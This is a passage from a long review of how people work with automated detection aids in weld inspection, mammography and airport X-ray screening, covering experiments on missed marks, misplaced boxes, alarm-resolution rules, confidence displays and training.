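A useful test would need known targets, as the 1995 flights over Florida had. A military could park real vehicles and decoys at sites unknown to the analysts, collect images in the usual way and have only some of the analysts use the system. Recording the software's marks separately from the analysts' final reports would show which errors people caught and which correct marks they rejected. A realistic test would also let analysts use their earlier images of each site and talk to their colleagues.

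## X-ray inspection in industry, cargo and medicine

Non-destructive testing means looking for defects in a part without ruining it, using X-rays, ultrasound or electric currents. An inspector who passes a weld this way may never learn whether it contained a crack. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, points out that the only way to know exactly how many defects a part has, and how large they are, is to slice it up and measure them.

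How often inspectors find defects in welds and castings depends on how the factory made the part. Because written standards allow some small flaws, measuring a defect can matter as much as finding it. Inspectors can get feedback by practising on images with known defects. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes a trial in which nine inspectors in advanced training saw their hits, misses and false alarms after each image. Their detection seems to have improved quickly, but the group was too small to confirm this.

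Cargo inspectors look for weapons, drugs, hidden people and goods that don't match the paperwork. A container holds far more than a suitcase, and unloading one to check an unclear shape can take hours. None of the experiments described below used images of containers, so any conclusions about cargo have to come from experiments on other jobs.

Mammograms are X-ray images of the breast, and their readers look for masses and for specks of calcium that may indicate cancer. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that about 0.86% of the mammograms in British screening show cancer. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer, but a missed cancer is found only when the woman develops symptoms or has her next screening, up to three years later.

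### Checking a list of weld defects

Bertović tested how well trainee inspectors catch an automated aid's errors, using eddy-current images instead of X-rays. These images show where a defect disturbs electric currents in the metal. She recruited 70 trainees who knew the basics of non-destructive testing but had never evaluated such data, and analysed the results of 68. They received seven images of a weld with 36 real defects, and a list of defects and sizes that the aid had supposedly produced. They had to check that the list was complete and the sizes were correct.

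Bertović had put seven errors in the list. On average, the trainees failed to correct just over half of them: 1.75 of the three missed defects, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false alarms. Every trainee accepted at least one error.

They also changed entries that were correct. The aid had found 91% of the defects, and the trainees raised this to 94%. But the aid had correctly sized 94% of the defects it found, and after the trainees' changes only 86% of the sizes were right. About 70% of the trainees changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that some had misunderstood the task. If so, better instructions might have prevented many of these errors, but an inspector who records a crack as smaller than it is could still put an unsafe part into service.

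Some of the accepted errors came from skipped checks. Screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that those who accepted more than one of the aid's misses had zoomed in on fewer places. About 25 of the 44 zoomed in around all 36 defects, but only eight of the full group of 68 reported them all, so at least 17 trainees zoomed in around every defect and still left at least one out of their report.

Half the trainees had read that the aid was "almost always correct" and half that it was "not always correct". Both groups rated its performance about equally afterwards, probably because they had seen the same errors. Trainees who spotted an error early accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who spotted their first one later. Spotting an error early may have kept trainees alert, or the better inspectors may have noticed errors sooner. The experiment had no unaided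 group, so it can't show how many of these defects the trainees would have found without the aid.

Experienced staff may expect too little from a second check. Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a defect another inspector had missed. In her own risk assessment, specialists rated eddy-current testing less prone to human failure than other methods because they trusted its software.

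### Cracks in chocolate

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) gives the clearest view of what people do after an aid marks the wrong place. It used photographs of chocolate moulds, not X-rays. Each of its two experiments tracked the eye movements of 30 people from a university's volunteer pool. In the second experiment, which was harder and better controlled, each mould contained 81 identical bars, and two-thirds of the moulds had one bar with a small fracture. Participants had five seconds to find it.

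Before each image, a simulated AI labelled the chocolate "faulty" or "okay". In half the trials, it also explained a "faulty" label by putting a red box around the supposed fracture. The next table gives the results.

| AI's output | Share of moulds | Errors, verdict only | Errors, verdict and box | Fracture looked at, verdict only | Fracture looked at, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
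| Fracture found, box correct | 47% | 33% | 2% | 74% | 94% |
| Fracture found, box misplaced | 10% | 29% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| Fracture missed, no box | 10% | 43% | 51% | 69% | 68% |
| Intact mould cleared, no box | 23% | 3% | 2% | – | – |
| False alarm | 10% | 10% | 7% | – | – |

The boxes cut the overall error rate from 24% to 12.5%. The AI's own verdicts were wrong 20% of the time, so people did worse than the AI when they worked without the boxes and better when they had them.

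The misplaced box was the exception. It raised the share of missed fractures by 25 percentage points and lowered the share of fractures that people looked at by 21 points, so most of the additional misses seem to have happened because people never looked at the fracture, rather than because they failed to recognise it. People spent about a second less on the rest of the mould, but total response times hardly changed because they also spent time on the empty box. A similarly shortened search would explain why airport screeners who missed knives after a miscue also took about as long as usual.

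On these trials, the AI had correctly judged the mould faulty. People who found an intact bar in the box apparently concluded that the verdict was wrong too. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Participants may also have decided that checking the other 80 bars wasn't worth the effort.

False alarms did little harm because an intact bar looks nothing like a fractured one, whereas a harmless object in a suitcase or a harmless lump in a breast can look much like the real target.

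The experiment is less informative about faults that the AI missed. Participants in both conditions, with and without boxes, had just read that the chocolate was okay, so comparing the conditions can't show how much that message raised the miss rate. Among people who saw only verdicts, the miss rate was 43% after a wrong "okay" and about 32% after a correct "faulty", but that gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice.

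### Cancers that the software did not mark

Research on mammogram readers has compared different people judging the same images with and without an aid, which the experiment on bombs in laptops did not do. The aid was ImageChecker, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases found that it made no significant difference to how many cancers they detected. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to show how its misses affected readers.

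*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases with many more software errors. Half the cases were cancers, and the software had failed to mark the right place in 20 of those 30. Twenty film readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's marks. They did so poorly that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the marks.

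| Cases that readers recalled for more tests | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers who used the software found 52% of the cancers overall, and readers without it found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had not marked.

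The two groups were not randomly assigned, so the aided readers may have been stricter or less skilled to begin with. The top row gives some reason to think so, because the aided readers did nine points worse there, and a correct mark should not make anyone miss a cancer. That gap could be due to chance. But if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers, and the misplaced marks for only 4 of the 13 points lost where marks were misplaced. However, the aided group included 12 radiologists and the unaided group only six, so the aided readers were, if anything, better qualified on paper.

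Experienced readers who re-examined six of the cancers, knowing where they were, thought they may have been invisible. Without those six, the gap between the groups was still 61% to 73%. The averages also imply that the unaided readers recalled nearly half of these six cases, compared with only 14% of normal ones, so something in the images must have looked suspicious, even if it wasn't the cancer itself.

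Aided readers found 21% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for unaided readers. Much of this drop seems to come from aided readers demanding more evidence before recalling a woman. On cases without marks, they recalled half as many normal women as unaided readers did. If they had become that much stricter without losing any skill, they would have found about 32% of the unmarked cancers, so strictness explains a little over half of the drop.

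Alberdi and colleagues propose that some readers stopped searching early, while others noticed something, saw that the software hadn't marked it, and decided it was harmless. The trial's instructions slightly support the second explanation, because readers were supposed to study the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. If they did, the lack of a mark couldn't have shortened that first look, but it could still have led them to dismiss something they had found suspicious. In the earlier trial, too, readers did better with the software on normal cases they had been unsure about. Being reassured by the lack of a mark would spare healthy women more tests, but it would also lead readers to miss some cancers.

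Experience with the software had taught the readers to take a lack of marks as a sign that a case was normal. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, it had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with 6 to 11 normal cases. Roughly four in five normal cases had marks, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, but a normal case was about three times as likely as a cancer to have none. The readers were not warned that the new set was different, with cancers making up a third of its unmarked cases. Only ten readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

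### Wrong boxes when cancers are rare

Half the cases in the test by Alberdi and colleagues were cancers. Cancers were rarer in the experiments by Kunar and colleagues, which each tested 24 volunteers without medical training. The researchers pasted images of masses into real mammograms and, in some experiments, added a red box as the aid. When a target was present, the box was right 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time and absent 20% of the time. The unaided figures come from separate experiments, and in the bottom two rows people looked for several kinds of cancerous and benign mass.

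| Cancers missed | No aid | Correct box | Wrong box | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar cancer, in 50% of images | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 2% |
| One familiar cancer, in 2% of images | 10% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| Various masses, in 50% of images | 9% | 2% | 25% | 14% |
| Various masses, in 4% of images | 20% | 3% | 24% | 16% |

Kunar and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the boxes. The strongest evidence, in the second row, is that people missed 26% of the rare cancers that the aid left unmarked, but only 10% when they had no aid.

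Prevalence could explain part of that increase. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of the images in the unaided experiment. People who respond to how rare targets are would miss more of them at 0.5%, even if they had no opinion about the aid. People with the aid also judged 5,000 images in which cancers were rare, instead of 1,000, which may have bored them more.

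In the bottom row, people missed slightly fewer unmarked cancers with the aid than without it, but they also gave many more false alarms, so the result isn't clear evidence against over-reliance. With the aid, they reported a mass in 32% of the empty images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% in the unaided experiment.

These false alarms hide some of the harm done by a wrong box. Participants scored a hit by pressing a key for "present", without having to say where the mass was, so someone fooled by the box could get credit for a cancer they had never noticed. If people who overlook a mass report one as often as they do on a similar image without any, they overlooked about 46% of the cancers when the box was in the wrong place, 24% when the box was missing and 23% when they had no aid. By this estimate, a wrong box doubled the share of cancers overlooked, and a missing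 box made almost no difference. The figures are rough because false alarm rates varied widely between participants.

Answers to a second question in the same experiment fit this account. After reporting a mass, people said whether it was cancerous or benign. For cancers, they were right about 60% of the time when the box was somewhere other than on the cancer, and 74% when there was no box. Presumably some of them were judging whatever was inside the box.

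These volunteers had only brief training, but specialists also miss more when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of test cancers inserted into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when half the cases were positive.

### What clinical studies measure

Studies in clinics usually measure whether readers do better overall with the software, not whether they catch its errors. Suppose software marks 90 of every 100 cancers. If the lack of a mark lowers detection of the other ten by 25 percentage points, readers miss 2.5 more cancers, and if the marks raise detection of the 90 by just 3 points, they find 2.7 more. The total rises by only 0.2, so a study of the total would find no effect.

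Something like this may have happened in the British trial. AuntMinnieEurope reported that, in a later analysis, the software helped or hurt depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. Müller and colleagues, citing 2008 work by Alberdi's group, say that it helped weaker readers and made stronger ones worse. Skilled readers benefit less from the software's marks, and they have more correct suspicions that they might give up.

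Early software gave discouraging results in routine screening. Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammograms and found that false positives rose significantly and biopsies rose by 20% after clinics introduced it, according to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. By contrast, the readers Alberdi and colleagues tested recalled slightly fewer normal cases with software than without it. Another large British trial, cited by Kunar and colleagues, found that one reader with software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. Kunar and colleagues add that the trial made it difficult to work out how many cancers the readers had missed.

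Fenton's figures are for software that is about twenty years old, and later systems may be much more accurate. But a higher detection rate in a clinic would not show how readers behave when a newer system is wrong. To find that out, researchers would have to go back to the cancers that appeared after a clear screening, check which ones the software had failed to mark, and compare how often readers with and without it had recalled those women.

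### From mammograms to bags and welds

Whether these results apply elsewhere depends partly on what a person can verify in the image.

| | What the image lets a person check | What settles the question | What reveals a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld or casting | The size and shape of a flaw, against a standard | Cutting the part open | Often nothing, unless the part fails |
| Freight container | Whether the shapes fit the declared goods | Unloading it | Often nothing |
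| Mammogram | How an area looks in two views and in the other breast | A biopsy | Symptoms, or the next screening |
| Chocolate mould | Whether a bar matches its neighbours | A closer look | A customer, perhaps |
| Cabin bag | The parts of a bomb or the outline of a weapon | Opening the bag | Often nothing, except in tests |

The mammogram results probably apply best to threats that are visible but ambiguous, such as a bomb built into a laptop. A screener who notices an odd block beside the battery is in much the same position as a mammogram reader who notices a faint shadow, if the software meant to detect such targets hasn't marked it. The results from Alberdi and colleagues make it more plausible that the lack of a red frame contributed to screeners missing some of the bombs in electronics, but they don't show how many. The results apply less well to a bomb with its wires and detonator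 in plain view, which most screeners recognise without help.

Mammography software also marked most normal cases, whereas explosives detectors leave most harmless bags unmarked. An unmarked mammogram was unusual enough to seem reassuring, but screeners see unmarked bags nearly all day and may find them less so. Mammogram readers were also looking for the same disease as the software, while screeners have to look for guns and knives as well as explosives, which gives them a reason to keep searching when the detector marks nothing.

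The consequences of acting on a doubtful mark also differ. A screener can have a bag opened within minutes, while a woman recalled after a mammogram may face a biopsy and months of worry. Mammogram readers therefore have a better reason than screeners to drop a suspicion that the software doesn't support. Bombs, unlike tumours, can also be chosen to evade detection. An attacker who learned which ones an explosives detector fails to mark could use one of those, and the detector would then miss bombs more often than tests on a fixed set of images suggest.

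For welds, the chocolate experiment may be a better guide when the flaw is a thin crack in an otherwise uniform part, because the hard part is finding the crack, and a box in the wrong place could lead the inspector to stop looking. Weld inspectors usually have more than five seconds, which should help if they use the time. Judging pores and faint shadows is more like reading mammograms, because the inspector has to decide whether a visible mark matters. A written standard makes that decision easier if the inspector measures the flaw correctly, but Bertović's trainees made the aid's measurements worse.

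## Rules, displays and training meant to catch aid failures

An airport can stop screeners from dismissing true alarms by sending every bag the aid marks to secondary search, a rule called automated decision. Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared this rule with on-screen alarm resolution and with no aid in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The screeners differed in experience and in familiarity with such aids.

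Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, at a level Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered acceptable for a working checkpoint. The aid helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they already recognised complete bombs well. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both.

### Searching every marked bag

If secondary search always finds the bomb, the share of bombs that an airport stops under automated decision is

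H = Haid + (1 − Haid) × Hunmarked

Here Haid is the aid's hit rate and Hunmarked is the share of unmarked bombs that the screener stops. The screener can add to the aid's detections but can't remove any, so the rule catches at least as many bombs as the aid alone.

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters when bombs are hidden in electronics. It tested only on-screen alarm resolution, but its figures can be used to estimate the results of automated decision, if screeners would have judged the unmarked images the same way under both.

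| | Trays, screener may dismiss alarms | Trays, every alarm searched | Bags, screener may dismiss alarms | Bags, every alarm searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs stopped | 54% | 85% | 39% | 80% |
| Harmless images stopped | 9% | 18% | 4% | 13% |

Searching every marked item would have stopped about 31 more of every 100 bombs in trays and about 40 more of every 100 in bags. Staff would also have searched about nine more of every 100 harmless items.

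The rule also makes it less risky to let passengers leave laptops in their bags. Leaving electronics in bags instead of trays lowers detection by 15 points if screeners may dismiss alarms, but by only about 5 if they may not. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend leaving electronics packed at airports whose aid meets the C2 standard, as long as every alarm leads to a search. Passengers then unpack faster and there are fewer items to scan, so the airport could use some of the time saved for the additional searches.

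### The case for letting screeners dismiss alarms

The objection to automated decision is that it increases the number of searches. An aid with a false alarm rate of 5% marks 50 of every 1,000 harmless bags, and one with a rate of 20% marks 200. Screeners would have stopped some of these anyway. In the 2022 experiment, they stopped 8–13% of the harmless images that the aid had marked. At that rate, automated decision adds about 45 searches per 1,000 harmless bags with the better aid and about 180 with the poorer one.

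Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour and each search takes three minutes (both figures are invented). The better aid's alarms would take up half of one person's time, while the poorer aid's would fully occupy two people and make passengers wait whenever several alarms came at once. Huegli and colleagues say this loss of efficiency is why some countries still let screeners resolve alarms on the screen.

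This case is weaker when false alarm rates are lower and stronger when an airport uses more detectors. If an airport ran separate detectors for explosives, guns and knives, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors were independent, about 14% of harmless bags would set off at least one false alarm. The airport might then apply automated decision only to explosives, which screeners find hardest to judge by eye, and let screeners dismiss marks on objects with a familiar shape.

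The number of needless searches for each additional find depends heavily on how common threats are. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* lists 840 images from real inspections that contained contraband and that the inspectors had cleared but the software had rejected. Following the software's decisions would have stopped all of them, along with 4,473 harmless images that the inspectors had rightly cleared, or about five needless searches for each additional find. But a quarter of all the inspected images contained contraband. If only 1% did, and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 180 needless searches for each additional find.

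### What automated decision leaves to the screener

Automated decision does not help with threats that the aid does not mark. In the 2022 experiment, the aid left a quarter of the bombs and all the guns and knives unmarked. Screeners therefore still have to examine every image.

Screeners might look less carefully for unmarked bombs once the machine makes the final decision on explosives. They might also look more effectively, because they no longer spend time deciding about marked objects. The estimates for automated decision assume neither change. An airport could test this assumption by comparing how many unmarked bombs screeners find with and without automated decision.

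The rule works for miscues only if the secondary search covers the whole bag. If the aid frames a piece of cheese, the bag is then opened and the searcher finds the knife beside the cheese, whether or not the first screener saw the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest automated decision or clear instructions as remedies for miscues, but they tested neither. Searching every marked bag completely would also take longer, which matters most where the false alarm rate is high.

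### Dismissing only what the screener can identify

A third rule, between these two, lets screeners clear a marked bag only if they can identify the marked object. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) recommends a similar rule, under which any alarm a screener cannot resolve leads to a secondary search, with the effort adapted to the risk. The newsletter shows a bag with three red frames, one around an explosive and two around harmless material. A screener who cannot tell the three apart should have the bag searched, even after many false alarms.

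Signal detection theory shows when this rule is worthwhile. Suppose an airport wants screeners to stop 90% of the bombs in marked bags. If they judge marked objects with a d′ of 3, they can dismiss 96% of false alarms and still meet that target. If their d′ is 1, they can dismiss only 39%. The rule therefore avoids most searches of bags marked for objects such as shoes and chargers, but fewer of those marked for blocks of food, where a wrong dismissal is most likely. It does not help with threats that the aid fails to mark, and it depends on screeners knowing when they are unsure.

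For hold baggage, some airports could use a fixed protocol for resolving alarms. In a conference paper, Hättenschwiler and colleagues describe such protocols as a way to make the screener's decision easier and conclude that a protocol could raise d′ further with 3D images. The claim is cautious and concerns a different job, but it suggests that there are options besides having screeners obey alarms or leaving them to their own methods.

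### Shading instead of boxes

The person sees the same red box whether the software's confidence is 51% or 99%. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tried shading the image instead, with stronger colour for higher confidence.

In three of the seven experiments, people recruited online looked for McDonald's restaurants in grey satellite images of American towns. A neural network had analyzed each image in small overlapping patches. One version of the images had a red box wherever the network's confidence exceeded 50%. This gave a median of six boxes per image, although no image contained more than one restaurant. Another version was tinted red in proportion to the network's confidence, and a third had no marks.

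In the first of these experiments, 84 participants searched images that always contained a restaurant. They clicked until they found it, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. The second experiment had 90 participants, left the restaurant out of a third of the images and let people give up. The third, with 90 others, allowed one answer per image and gave feedback only afterwards.

| | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
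|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: seconds to find the restaurant | 9.7 | 7.4 | about 5 |
| First experiment: wrong clicks per image | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Second experiment: restaurants found | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Second experiment: seconds to clear an empty image | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Third experiment: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Third experiment: d′ | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

To calculate d′, Kneusel and Mozer treated each image as 100 separate patches. They converted the share of empty images with a wrong answer into a false alarm rate per patch:

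FPpatch = 1 − (1 − FPimage)^(1/100)

The number of patches affects the size of d′ but, according to Kneusel and Mozer, not the comparison between displays. The network alone scored between 2.0 and 2.2, so people with either kind of mark did better than both the network and people without marks. They think this happened because people and the network had different strengths. The network was good at the fine texture of roofs and car parks, while people knew that such restaurants usually stand on busy roads.

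Shading had a clear advantage over boxes in the first two experiments. In the third, the difference in d′ was only borderline when calculated for each person separately. These individual scores were noisy because each person saw only 12 images per display.

Shading helped people find some of the targets that a box-drawing aid would have missed. In the second experiment, the network's confidence was below 50% for about a quarter of the restaurants, so these had no box. People found more of them with shading than with boxes or without marks, presumably because a faint tint drew their attention to the spot. But if the network's confidence is close to zero, the target stays grey, and shading is no better than no marks.

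It is less clear that shading protects people from wrong marks. In the first experiment, people made fewer wrong clicks with shading than with boxes, but they knew there was a restaurant somewhere and lost little by guessing. In the third, people gave more wrong answers on empty images with either display than with no marks, and the two displays did not reliably differ. Shading could make a miscue worse if the network gives the wrong object high confidence. People found restaurants faster when the network's confidence was higher, and more so with shading than with boxes, so they were evidently drawn to the strongest colour.

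People took about a fifth longer to clear images without a target with shading than with boxes. Two more seconds per scene may not matter to an analyst, but they would matter at a checkpoint because nearly every bag is harmless. The participants were also beginners, and Kneusel and Mozer did not establish how much experts would gain.

The result still differs from Bartlett and McCarley's finding with coloured dots, where a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was brought no benefit. This may be because people have to weigh a number against their own impression, while shading also shows them where to look first. If so, graded confidence may help people more with searching than with deciding.

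### Four messages instead of two

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested graded warnings in a simulated subway checkpoint. Graduate students had nine seconds to decide whether a bag contained a gun, a knife, scissors or a cutter, and 30% of bags did. A yes-or-no alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", while a likelihood alarm could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe" for less certain results. Both put a red rectangle around anything the aid detected. Each student viewed 100 images with each format, using an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

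With the yes-or-no alarm, d′ rose with the aid's reliability. With the likelihood alarm, d′ was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the 2.56 the aid would have scored alone. Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable aids and that yes-or-no alarms are better for reliable ones, because finer gradations then add little information and cause confusion.

The aid's settings do not support the part about information. These are the expected numbers for the 90% aid in 100 images:

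| Message | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags | Share with a prohibited item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

A bag marked "Possible safe" was more than twelve times as likely to contain a prohibited item as one marked "Safe". A student who spent a little longer on the nine "Possible safe" bags could have caught two of the aid's three misses. The messages were informative, so if the drop in performance is real, it came from how the students used them.

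The surprising result may not be real, because it rests on only six people. Zhou analysed 18 students, six at each level of reliability. All six used both formats, which makes the comparison fairer, but each judged only 30 bags with a prohibited item in each format. Zhou had recruited 21 students and explains only one of the three exclusions, a man who was less accurate than the aid. Excluding people for that reason removes those who make poor use of an aid. The experiment is a reason to test likelihood alarms before installing them, but it is too small to show when to use them.

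Zhou also reports that students with the yes-or-no alarm outperformed the aid by 70% at the lowest reliability, 41% at the middle level and 11% at the highest. Their d′ works out at about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. Nobody did the task unaided, but Zhou puts the students' own d′ at roughly 2. If that is right, students with the least reliable aid did no better than they would have without it, and the 70% margin mainly reflects how weak the aid was.

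Zhou calls the third format "automated decision", but it resembles the alarm-only screening that some new airport software allows, not the airport rule of the same name. The software hid every bag it classified as safe, so the students could not catch the prohibited items it missed, which were nine of 30 at 70% reliability and three of 30 at 90%. But they had about two-thirds fewer images to check at the highest reliability level.

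Zhou left this format out of the d′ comparison because it changes what the person has to decide, so the students' ratings are the only results for it. Those with the 70% aid considered it unacceptable, while those with the 90% aid rated it highest on all five measures of trust, although only one of these differences was statistically reliable. Users' comfort with such a system is poor evidence that it is safe, because they never see the bags in which it missed something.

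### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Another approach is to let people check the aid's reasoning. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people, mostly students, on 120 simulated missions. Participants had up to 60 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. An aid recommended one of the vehicles. The aid was correct on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the rest.

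Everyone saw the aid's scores for both vehicles. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards on the route it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm, they could notice by comparing its figures with the map. They also had to say whether its information was accurate, so a lucky guess did not count as a correct decision.

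The additional detail made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. It also removed their tendency to reject more good advice when the aid was less reliable, but did not reduce their tendency to accept more bad advice when it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest this is because people check a reliable aid less and so may not look at the explanation.

In screening terms, the remedy made people less likely to dismiss true alarms but did not reduce their trust in false ones. It is unlikely to help with misses, because an aid that has found nothing has no object to explain. It also requires reasoning that a person can check. Participants could check whether a thunderstorm was missing in a few seconds, but a screener cannot check a density measurement by looking at a lump. A weaker form of the same idea is to tell people in general terms why an aid fails. In the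 test by Chavaillaz and colleagues, this slowed students down without raising their d′.

### Looking before the marks appear

Changing when the marks appear may be more useful against misses and miscues. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 experiment on radiologists by Zheng and colleagues. Marks that appeared with the image worsened the radiologists' performance, mainly because they found fewer of the unmarked targets. Marks that appeared after they had given a first interpretation had little effect.

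That finding supports letting screeners search before they see the aid's marks. But if marks shown late do little harm because they change little, they also can't help much. A second look also takes time, and screeners often spend only a few seconds on a bag, so the method seems better suited to inspecting satellite scenes or welds.

Some medical software estimates how likely a suspicious place is to be cancer only when the reader selects it. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2013 study in which such a system improved readers' judgement compared with ordinary marks. Because the reader chooses where to look, the software should not cause miscues, but it also cannot help with a target the reader has not noticed.

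Software could also monitor the person instead of the image. In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) built an aid that tracks a person's eyes and estimates whether they have looked at enough of an image. It displays a red "Explore" until they have, then a green "Move On". If they try to leave too early, it can briefly highlight cluttered areas they have not examined.

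Eighteen people used it to look for a person, possibly armed, in short simulated aerial videos. The average time per video fell from 2.9 to 1.9 seconds, and hit and false alarm rates did not change reliably. The number of videos completed in 20 minutes rose only from 54 to 58, probably because answering the questions took much of the time.

Deza and colleagues propose, but have not tested, combining this with software that marks targets, so that it could warn a person whose search has become too short. That would address both unmarked threats and miscues, at least where people miss the target because they never look at it. It would need an eye tracker at every screen and measurements of how visible each kind of target is at different distances from where the person is looking. Those are manageable to collect for a figure on the ground, but much harder for every weapon that could be in a suitcase.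 Half the videos in their experiment contained a person, and a warning tuned to that rate might send a baggage screener back to search thousands of harmless bags.

### Practising with an aid that fails

People who have never seen an aid fail may not check it, so trainers can make it fail on purpose. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some of the aid's rare failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. But their checks were still incomplete, and someone trained this way could still follow a wrong diagnosis.

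To check a diagnosis in that task, people had to look up readings that were available on request. A screener already has the whole image on the screen and may look straight at a bomb without recognising it. The training should therefore help more when screeners cut a search short than when they can't identify a threat.

The closest thing to a test of such training with airport screeners is the practice that Huegli and colleagues gave their participants. In their 2022 experiment, screeners practiced on 56 images with feedback. If the mix of images matched the main test, each screener saw two or three bombs, and many never saw one that the aid had missed. In the 2025 experiment, the 66 practice images included eight bombs, two of which the aid would have left unmarked. Everyone within a group had the same kind of practice, so neither experiment shows whether it helped.

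Proper training would need to include far more failures than ordinary practice does. At the rates of the 2022 experiment, a screener would have to judge about 1,900 images to see 20 unmarked bombs. Trainers would have to deliberately select images with unmarked bombs, and images of bags that contain a knife but where the frame surrounds something else. They would not need to do this for false alarms, which screeners see every day at work. Threat image projection could continue the training on the job if some of the projected bombs had no frame.

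Which failures a course shows matters as much as how many. Madhavan and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid miss easy targets trusted it less on difficult ones. A course full of obvious bombs that the aid failed to frame could teach screeners to search more carefully, but also to dismiss true alarms on laptops. Using difficult bombs, or showing in the same session what the aid detects and people miss, might avoid this. The risk would be lower at an airport with automated decision, because screeners there cannot dismiss alarms.

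Training people to recognise threats can help with all three kinds of failure, since a screener who knows what a bomb or knife looks like can judge a marked object, notice an unmarked one and see the knife beside the cheese. CASRA cites a study of 5,717 screeners at more than 70 airports, in which detection improved greatly with computer-based training. The gains were largest at first, and after about 50 hours training mainly maintained the skill. CASRA also cites a study in which training worked well when it adapted to each screener and used a large library of images from many angles, but a fixed programme with a smaller library had no effect.

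Even good training can't teach screeners to tell materials apart when the image doesn't contain the information needed to do so. CASRA wants screeners who resolve alarms to learn that some explosives are hard to distinguish from harmless organic material, and reports that the difficulty seems to persist with 3D images. Learning this would not raise screeners' d′ for such objects, but it would lead them to send more bags to be opened and searched, as automated decision also does.

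## How laboratory results compare with professional screeners and TSA tests

Many experiments on aids use students, who can learn to look for guns and knives in a few minutes. Airport screeners have passed a certification test, and European rules require them to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Results from students may not apply to screeners, who may know better what threats look like or treat an aid's advice differently.

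### Students and screeners with the same aid

In a 2019 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues gave certified screeners and students the same task, and analysed the results of 30 people from each group. The screeners had an average of about 16 months' experience. Each person judged 265 greyscale images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or knife. Half of each group worked unaided. The others had an aid and could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag and a red frame around the suspicious object.

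The aid was 75% reliable and never missed a weapon. Half of its errors were false alarms and half were miscues, in which it marked the wrong object in a bag with a weapon. If the 75% refers to all images, the aid made errors on a quarter of the harmless bags and a quarter of the bags with a weapon. The researchers told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
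|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Bags with a weapon stopped | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.3 | – | 4.0 |

The second and third rows are estimates from the average d′ and response bias in each group.

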